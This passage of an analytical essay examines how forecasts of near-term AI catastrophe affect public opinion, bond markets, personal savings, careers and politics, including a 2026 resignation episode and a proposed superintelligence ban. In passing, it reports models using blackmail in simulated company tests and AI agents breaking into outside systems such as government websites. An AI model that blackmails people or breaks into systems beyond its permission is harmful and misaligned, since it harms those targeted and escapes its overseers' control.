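Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more willing to support any of those policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change what people wanted the government to do.

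UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) complicates this a little. It states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. That is plausible, but when researchers compare several groups on several questions, one odd result can easily be due to chance.

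If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people, which gave the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. A difference of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The study is therefore good evidence against the kind of large effect campaigners might hope for, but it could have missed a small one.

It also tested the effect of reading a date, which may be very different from the effect of believing it. The forecasts barely changed participants' estimates of when job losses would happen. Suppose only one reader in ten believed the 2026 date, and those readers became 20 percentage points more likely to support retraining. Support in the whole group would rise by just two points, and the researchers would probably not detect the effect, even though it was strong among the readers who believed the date.

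People may also have seen no reason to hurry. A government can start paying a basic income after jobs disappear, so someone could believe that AI will take her job in two years and still think the policy can wait. But any measure against extinction has to come before it happens. A near date might therefore raise support for a treaty on dangerous AI more than it did for retraining. It might also raise support less, since people can picture losing a job far more easily than the death of everyone. Menon and Zhang asked about neither treaties nor extinction, so we can't tell from their experiment which guess is right.

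### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often say extinction warnings distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading false information or repeating social prejudices in hiring. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people.

The first experiment ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with another 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

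The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests run.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
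| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms, if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Five of the six figures in the other rows are rises, whereas distraction would have produced falls. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger June experiment was partly an attempt to repeat that result. Its estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as May's among the people surveyed in June. Even a plain average of the two results is a fall of only about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

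Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people much less worried about present harms. But the complaint about distraction is partly about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time to divide between the two dangers, even if one person can worry more about both at once. An online survey that measures opinions minutes after people read five headlines can't show how editors and politicians make that division.

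In the June results, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present harms, and less likely to cause it. But they rated the *impact* of the two about equally, even though the question asked how significant each would be if it happened. This is strange, because if participants were thinking of everyone dying, they should have rated extinction far higher. They may have imagined something milder, or the ten-point scale may have left too little room at the top to show the difference.

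The experiments compared subjects but did not vary dates, so they don't show whether "extinction by 2030" alarms people more than "extinction by 2060". To test that, researchers would need to attach different years to the same extinction warning, ask readers whether they believed the year, and survey them again some weeks later to see whether any effect had lasted.

### Making a risk feel close

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction because the public is more concerned about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction stories to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and report that message tests on 1,063 people support this. They work in advocacy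 and communications, so they know the practical problem well but have a professional interest in which messages campaigners choose.

"Close" in this advice means close to a person's own life, which is different from close in time. An imminent war in a distant country often feels remote, while an inherited disease can feel personal even when it is decades away. Menon and Zhang changed the date of a danger, whereas Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, in *The As-If Machine* (2026), changed how personal it felt.

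They built a program that asks people about their lives and helps them write a story in which a disaster happens to them. It composes an opening from their answers and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment with 1,007 Americans, some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training. In another, with 894 people, the stories were about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some participants read a professionally written story related to the subject, and others used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

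Writing the story made both risks feel closer. Compared with reading, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, enough to move an average person to about the 64th percentile. Compared with writing about something irrelevant, the effects were 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations, respectively.

Opinions about policy changed less reliably. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading and 0.67 compared with irrelevant writing. Support for science funding rose by only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. The stories raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading among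 people who knew little about science funding, but the effect was close to zero among the rest.

That explanation is uncertain, because the two experiments also differed in their questions and the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were. If the explanation is right, feeling closer to the danger should have affected opinions about AI more in 2017, when few people had thought about it, than it would today.

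The vivid detail of a 14-month wait helped some participants imagine the problem, but others refused to believe it. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Putting a year in an AI warning likewise makes the danger easier to picture but gives readers something definite to reject. That fits the suggestion that Menon and Zhang's participants found 2060 easier to accept than 2026.

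All these effects come from surveys that people took right after the task, and neither subject was AI. Stories about one's own life can also draw attention away from government. About an eighth of those who criticized the science-funding exercise said they had become absorbed in their own predicament and stopped thinking about funding as a public question.

Research on climate policy suggests that looking further ahead can also raise support. Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, followed people who had just become parents and similar people who had not. Parenthood raised support for action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points. Two further survey experiments suggested that part of the increase came from caring more about the distant future. Having a child changes much else in a person's life, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a longer view. Still, the birth gave parents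 a reason to care about what would happen in fifty years without bringing the danger any nearer.

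## What people who expect catastrophe soon do

Camping's followers gave up money for their date, but most people who say that the end is near never face such a test. In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy discusses the scare over the Mayan calendar, which was due to reset in December 2012. In an Ipsos poll that May, one in seven people worldwide reported believing that the end was near. Yet as far as Levy could see, few of them lost sleep, made sure to visit loved ones or took out large loans they hoped never to repay. He concludes that they didn't really believe it and were absorbed in a story, like viewers of a television series about ancient aliens.

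Levy has no figures on what these people did, and not taking out loans is weak evidence of disbelief. Someone who saw a 5% chance of catastrophe by the predicted date would still have seen a 95% chance of having to repay the bank. Visiting one's parents is a much smaller sacrifice, so not doing it is better evidence of disbelief.

He thinks climate scientists who predict disaster do behave like believers, since some are anxious about the future or decide not to have children. He thinks it is too soon to judge whether experts who fear AI are true believers responding to good evidence.

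### What safety leaders expect

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and neighboring fields, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2033 of AGI, meaning AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. About a fifth put the 50% date at 2030 or earlier.

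Respondents also estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power.

In a group of 59 people, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but their dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. If the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would still turn up by chance a little more than 5% of the time.

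The dates by which they expected AGI were more closely related to their priorities. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned toward spending less. When the organizers asked which fields most needed extra resources, advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which placed tenth of fourteen.

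The organizers had invited people who already worked on catastrophic risks, so the survey can't show what experts in general believe. One critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, sent them memos promoting those ideas and then polled them. An organizer replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. The published questions did not cover what respondents had done about their own savings or families.

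### What interest rates can show

Bond prices reflect the behavior of millions of people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains why these prices might reveal beliefs about AI. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they will want to borrow against their future wealth, because people like to spread their spending over their lives. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they will want to spend what they have while they can. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise until enough people are willing to.

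In a simple version of the theory,

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *p* + *γ* × *g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the return people want just for waiting a year, *p* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth in what people consume, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, a jump in growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the interest rate by 16 percentage points. A 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about 5.

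*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) developed the argument formally. In an earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, Chow and colleagues had pointed out that real interest rates over thirty to fifty years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for rates to rise. In its model, people expect AI to shift income from workers to whoever controls the AI, with richer households gaining control of more of it, and this alone raises rates substantially.

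Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not widely expect extinction soon. If they all gave it a 50% chance within ten years, rates would be about 7 points higher, which would be easy to see. However, if every investor accepted the summit's median of 25% by 2100, treated all of that risk as extinction and spread it evenly over the years, rates would rise by only about 0.4 points. Inflation, wars or central banks could easily hide a rise that small.

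A few people would also struggle to correct the market, even if they were right. An investor who bets on extinction can't collect if she wins, because she will be dead. She can gain only by borrowing and spending now, and if she is wrong, she has to repay the money with interest. Fear of AI can even lower interest rates, because people who are unsure whether they will keep their jobs may save more.

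Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The argument above predicts that impressive new models will push yields up. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

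To check whether the fall in yields was due to chance, the two economists drew random trading days from the same years 5,000 times and measured yields around those. If releases had no effect, a change as extreme as the one they found between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after it would occur about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side, it would occur 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Another test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for AGI earlier.

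In the economists' simplest model, the average AI release led investors either to expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering. It would be strange for news of faster AI progress to have either effect.

A less strange explanation is that investors think AI will help the government pay its debts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, and would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, the debt would settle near 124% of national income instead of reaching 172% by 2055. AI profits might also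 go mainly to wealthy households that save most of what they earn, and the extra saving would lower interest rates.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall in yields a puzzle. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the same research found that yields rose around releases of models whose weights anyone can download, so any explanation of the fall may have to account for this rise too. Andrews and Farboodi accept that their own data cannot settle which explanation is right. Investors seem to treat new models as important news about the economy, but nobody can tell from bond yields whether they are afraid of dying.

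### Retirement savings and gifts

Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article for The Atlantic, that Nate Soares says he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from a near date. He still had a use for his savings and wanted them within reach. In February 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, he wrote that he expected to need his money "sometime in the next 3 years", because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%. When asked what for, he said he would donate large parts of it, some to people in poverty and some to work that might help AGI go better. His case also shows the risk of budgeting only up to a median date. By January 2026 his median had moved to the end of 2030, almost seven years after he made the remark.

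*No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a personal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from a conversation at a London party in 2022. An AI alignment researcher told the essayist that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is hearsay about one employer. Several readers replied that they still paid into their own pensions, and one suggested that people working to prevent catastrophes could think of the money as a performance bonus.

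*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* offers a savings rule for people who expect catastrophe soon. Under this rule, someone who sees a 40% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time she retires should save 40% as much as she otherwise would.

Someone who reduces her retirement savings in proportion to her chance of needing them will save too little. Suppose she has $100 to divide between today and old age, and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her at either time. If she were sure to need the money later, she would save $50. With a 40% chance of needing it, the rule would have her save $20, but she does best to save 0.4/1.4 of the $100, or about $29, because having almost no money in old age would be much worse than spending slightly less now. The rule also assumes that AI would make savings worthless, although people might survive its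 arrival and find that wealth mattered more than before.

Skipping a retirement account is a poor sign of belief for another reason. Kaufman (2024), in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, explains that Americans can usually withdraw money from these accounts earlier than they think, and that the accounts offer tax advantages and protection from creditors. A person who expects AGI in five years may lose more than she gains by avoiding one. People who avoid them may be sincere, but they may also just not know the rules.

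Spending records are harder to exaggerate than remarks to a journalist. Kaufman's *Donations* lists everything he and Julia Wise have given away since 2008. In most recent years they gave about half of their income, but in 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%. Some of the money went to groups that work on AI policy. They said they increased their giving because they saw more urgent opportunities and expected other donors to give more over the next few years, neither of which requires expecting the world to end.

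### Careers, children and protest

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left because, she said, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate". Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells her story from Forbes and also reports an argument about careers rather than extinction. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, reasoned that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, every year in college shortens that career by a year. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

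Jurković's argument works only for students who can already do useful work without the degree. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?*, a student asked about dropping out, and one respondent strongly discouraged it for almost anyone who wanted an influential career.

Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. She had gone to MIT hoping to meet other people who wanted to make AI safe, so the belief that catastrophe is near doesn't alone explain why she left college for activism. Similarly, Kokotajlo began following the field around 2013, years before he came to expect AGI soon. If many people in AI safety are like them, comparing them with the general public will make traits they had before joining look like effects of believing that time is short.

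People who changed their plans after changing their forecasts of when AGI will arrive are better evidence. One participant in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* gave up on having a second child after raising the chance of AGI by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. Another parent, writing elsewhere, was spending two-thirds of the time working in San Francisco while the rest of the family lived in Boston. If AGI had still seemed thirty years away, that parent would probably have been looking to settle in Boston.

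Both were comparing their lives with what they would otherwise have done, and they could be wrong about that. People who change nothing also have less reason to write about it, though some do. One parent of four said that the risk from AI would not have been a reason to have fewer children.

A few people have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and other protesters stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's in London. Refusing food for days is painful and dangerous, so it is strong evidence that the strikers are sincere. It is much weaker evidence that they expect catastrophe soon, because people have also gone on hunger strike for causes with no deadline, such as votes for women.

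### Distress and advice against panic

*Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes everything as feeling both hopeless and "extremely urgent". The hopelessness comes from expecting to have almost no effect on the risk, and the urgency from thinking there may be no later chance to try. A fifteen-year-old reader wondered whether to study for exams that might not matter in five years.

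Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at OpenAI, responded with his own essay, *You will be OK*. In a note added on January 1, 2026, he said he was not promising safety to every reader. He thought AI would most likely improve life greatly for the vast majority of people, and that most young readers were well placed to benefit if they looked after their health and did not panic.

In the discussion of *You will be OK*, one reader objected that an unlikely danger can still deserve attention, just as people wear seat belts they will probably never need. Barak agreed about precautions but saw no reason to dwell on the danger constantly. A MIRI employee argued that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself. Experts disagree so widely, the employee wrote, that someone choosing a first career cannot tell which future to prepare for. Much of this distress is about work and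 money rather than extinction.

Writers who take the danger more seriously than Barak also warn against panic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, observes that religious people who expected Judgment Day soon often made poor decisions, even given their beliefs. He argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks doom is very likely and fairly near. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is sterner, rejecting any comfort that depends on believing things are better than the evidence suggests and advising readers not to look away.

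Such advice is evidence that these communities do more than stir up alarm. It also suggests that enough of their members are distressed for writers to address them, but a few essays are not enough to estimate how many. People who are coping well are less likely to post about it, and those in the worst state may not post at all.

Some accounts link distress to a change in when someone expects catastrophe. One person sought counseling after their expected date moved about twenty years closer within a few months, and compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants helped. The person kept saving for retirement but also spent more freely, threw more parties and began moving into AI work.

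In other accounts, the cause is less clear. The essayist who heard about the pensions had a vague sense of doom most mornings by February 2023, and listed dark winter days, an anxious temperament and uncertain funding as possible causes alongside AI. He also describes a doctoral student in machine learning who said in 2021 that AI was going to kill him. The student said he felt lonely and a bit crazy because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had left the program and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

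## How the public and critics respond

Beliefs like these reached a much larger audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI that improves itself. In the same thread, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade."

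Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend), replied within an hour and a half. He said Coxon was right, put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine people from AI companies, including Coxon, who spoke up within 72 hours. Anna Wang of Anthropic said the fear was common among her peers, but Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. Colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to post, so the replies don't measure how many AI builders agree with him.

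Politicians also responded quickly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counts dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty. According to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race to China. The following Monday he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

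### From "could" to a deadline

Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs, and his "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 90%. If the decade ends with 2030, his claim covered a little over four years. Hubinger gave his own probability, but for a ten-year period ending in September 2036.

A headline on a small news site, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), combined Hubinger's 10% estimate with Coxon's 2030 date and credited Coxon with both. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten-year period, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Chen's summary under the headline reports both statements correctly, but many people read only headlines.

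Care2's petition to Congress, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, invited the same mistake. Its title gives no time limit, but its first sentence says Anthropic researchers warn that AI could kill everyone by 2030. More than 29,000 people signed it. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* presented one employee's view as what "his company believes". The journalist Kat Tenbarge thinks the warning is baseless, but her *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) strengthened it, changing Coxon's "could" to "a good chance of killing us all in the next few years."

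Some retellings weakened the claim. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which is true of almost any disaster. Larger outlets tended to keep "could", but this did not always preserve the meaning. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the ten-year timeframe. International Business Times' *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (2026) also kept the word but added that lawmakers wanted Congress to act "Before It's Too Late".

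The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) objects, in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, to treating forecasts of dangerous AI as dates for extinction. He points out that a date is an extra claim. Someone who expects AI systems to have dangerous abilities by 2030 has not yet argued that companies will deploy those systems, that the systems will defeat every safeguard, or that everyone will be dead by then.

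The drift also affects how people will judge the warning later. If humanity is still alive at the start of 2031, people who remember the warning as a deadline will think it was wrong, even though Hubinger's estimate implies a nearly 90% chance that humanity survives until 2036.

### Why this warning spread

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier warnings. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, and his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril", he reached about a million in two days.

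The date Coxon gave may not explain the attention he received, although neither Leike nor Sharma gave a date in the lines that Lichtenberg quotes. Coxon's post naming the end of the decade had 24.1 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, so the figure of 100 million probably belongs to the post announcing his resignation. Hubinger's reply, which gave a longer period, had 40.2 million views.

Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right because the public had already turned against AI data centers. Polls and other tracking showed opposition becoming a majority in February and March 2026. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sharma resigned that same February. By September, people had also read about AI agents breaking into outside computer systems, and a senior colleague had publicly agreed with Coxon. Because these things all changed together, nobody can say which mattered most.

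Once a claim about a danger starts to spread, it can keep spreading without new evidence. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. When people repeat the claim, the danger becomes easier for others to recall. Those people then judge it to be more likely, so they repeat the claim too.

A related process, the information cascade, can mislead even careful people. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and anyone who looks into it has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. People announce their verdicts in turn, and the first two say it is right. The third looks into it and concludes that it is wrong. Because all three judgments are equally reliable, the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the warning is right, so she sensibly sides with the others. Everyone after her is in the same position.

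A thousand people may therefore endorse the warning based on two people's judgments. If the warning is wrong and each person judging alone errs 40% of the time, the first two will both endorse it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). When the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two decide. Including those cases, the crowd ends up wrong about 31% of the time, not much better than one person judging alone.

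As Lichtenberg stresses, a cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's hundred million views are no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma. Hubinger did add something, because his job gives him evidence that most people lack. But his colleagues see much of the same evidence and discuss it with one another, so nine posts from people in the industry are weaker evidence than nine independent opinions.

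### Polls in the autumn of 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Neither result means that most Americans expect to die. A person who sees a 1% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned about it, and someone can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, a similar share, 64%, did not think it "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate", and 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

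A poll taken after September 8 can't show that Coxon changed anyone's mind, because it doesn't measure what the same people thought in August. Even an identical poll from August would not be enough to show this. Suppose 58% had said "too fast" then and 64% said so in October, with a margin of error of 4 points each time. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, so chance could account for nearly all of the rise.

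If the rise was real, it could have had other causes. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. A pollster already conducting interviews could better separate these causes by comparing people who answered on September 7 with those who answered on September 9, before most of the other news arrived.

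### The charge that it is an old story

The science writer Philip Ball calls the claims "nothing new". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he recalls Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's "regular prophecies". A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

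An old warning hasn't necessarily failed, though. Bostrom wrote about machines that nobody had yet built, and he gave no date that has since passed. Miller's failed prediction is not evidence about such machines.

Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) makes a better version of the complaint. It argues that the loudest warnings come from one internet subculture, the rationalists, with its own teachers, rituals and salvation stories. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for its winter ceremony, with a choir, readings and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." People who meet like this have reasons besides the evidence to agree with one another, which is another reason not to count their opinions separately.

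The subculture can't account for everyone who is worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, became worried after decades of research on neural networks. He told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". But he had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", which undercuts his own authority on the number.

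### Whose interests the warning serves

Many critics suspect the companies of frightening people on purpose. Tenbarge calls apocalyptic talk "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. Saying that a machine might kill everyone also makes it sound powerful. Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, called the episode a psy-op, according to Duncan.

Coxon's conduct is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warning was marketing. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested. Drake Thomas, who still works there, wrote that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". That is only a promise, and Zeteo wonders whether he and his colleagues will keep it once Anthropic sells shares to the public. But the timing was bad for a sales campaign, because Anthropic was preparing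 that share sale, at a valuation some investors put at $2 trillion, and The Information thought the warning might complicate it.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took AI leaders' calls for such regulation as a sign that the danger was a hoax, but they are better evidence that some of those leaders are sincere.

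Ball thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe a myth about their own genius, though he does not accuse anyone of lying. He calls human extinction by AI "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". They are right that expertise is a problem, because training language models for a living gives someone no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a rogue system. But Ball's own examples show that the industry did not invent the story. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he published his book, and Hawking was a physicist at Cambridge.

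Suspicion of the industry is more useful for judging remedies. A company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit it. Care2 complains that the companies want to regulate themselves, using evaluators they choose. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the rivals had illegally coordinated the slowdown. The allegation has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but lawmakers need to know whether it is true before they let companies write their own limits.

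### The cost to present problems

Tenbarge also says that extinction talk helps companies while everyone else suffers from pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that it distracts readers much from these harms, and there is a little evidence from September 2026 on whether it distracts lawmakers.

Extinction warnings apparently did not distract California's government from other technology issues. Lau and colleagues report that Governor Gavin Newsom signed thirteen bills on children's safety online, seven on the energy and water that data centers use, and thirteen more on AI, including one that stops employers from relying on AI alone when deciding to fire someone. He signed them all in the same month, while extinction dominated the news. However, legislators had drafted most of these bills well before Coxon resigned, so a distraction that began in September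 might not show until the following year.

Evidence from Congress gives the complaint more support. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still wanted a special committee on AI, because it "would be a waste" to have their own staff learn about the subject. If members are this reluctant to spend time on AI, a hearing on extinction may well replace one on fake images.

Tenbarge also describes a harm unrelated to Congress. After she shared a skeptical post about the warning, anxious people flooded her with messages. Frightening people who can do nothing about a danger needs a justification, even if fear is appropriate when the danger is real, as supporters of the warning can reply. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026), Emily Forlini faults Coxon for not telling people what they are supposed to do.

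### Emergency powers on weak evidence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After that, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

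These are large powers, and the pause would last until the new department finished its work. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Davila Montenegro cites tests by Anthropic in which existing models used blackmail in simulated companies, so a strict regulator might decide that the ban covers products already in use. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants the risk taken seriously, called for "a more measured approach".

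The numbers behind such a bill are uncertain. Scribner collects estimates of the chance of doom that range from Amodei's 10% to 25% up to 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and not all of these people mean extinction by "doom". Davila Montenegro warns that breaking the problem into steps and multiplying guesses does not fix this, because the uncertainties may be linked. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of three steps: dangerous systems exist by 2030, they escape control, and they kill everyone. These same guesses imply a 2.7% chance of all three if the steps are independent, but a 30% chance if a single unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, decides all three.

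People who want action can answer that they don't need an exact number. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent far smaller disasters. Although Davila Montenegro has doubts about the deadline, he accepts that a credible way for AI to cause severe harm can justify precautions such as independent testing before anyone can estimate its probability precisely.

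That reply works well for precautions that impose little burden and can be reversed, but less well for a ban, because the same multiplication would justify almost any measure against any danger that somebody gives a 0.1% probability. A supporter of the Sanders–Casar bill would also have to show that a pause in one country reduces the risk. The bill partly accounts for this by directing the new department to seek international agreements. Legislators could limit the harm from a mistake by making the powers expire unless Congress renewed them.

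### What became of the promises

The table follows the main promises and demands of September, using the accounts of Solender, Roll Call and Lau and colleagues.

| Promise or demand | What followed |
|---|---|
| A special session of Congress on AI | House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before a recess lasting until after the November elections |
| New safety laws | Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills |
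| A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Sanders and Casar unveiled it on September 23 |
| A special House committee on AI | House Democratic leaders had not decided in September whether to create one if they won |
| A slower pace of development | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and said three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Outside checks on the companies | Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on September 29, with external auditors and a review committee |

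*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. The companies moved faster than the legislators but could also change their positions faster, and by November Amodei was calling a complete stop undesirable.

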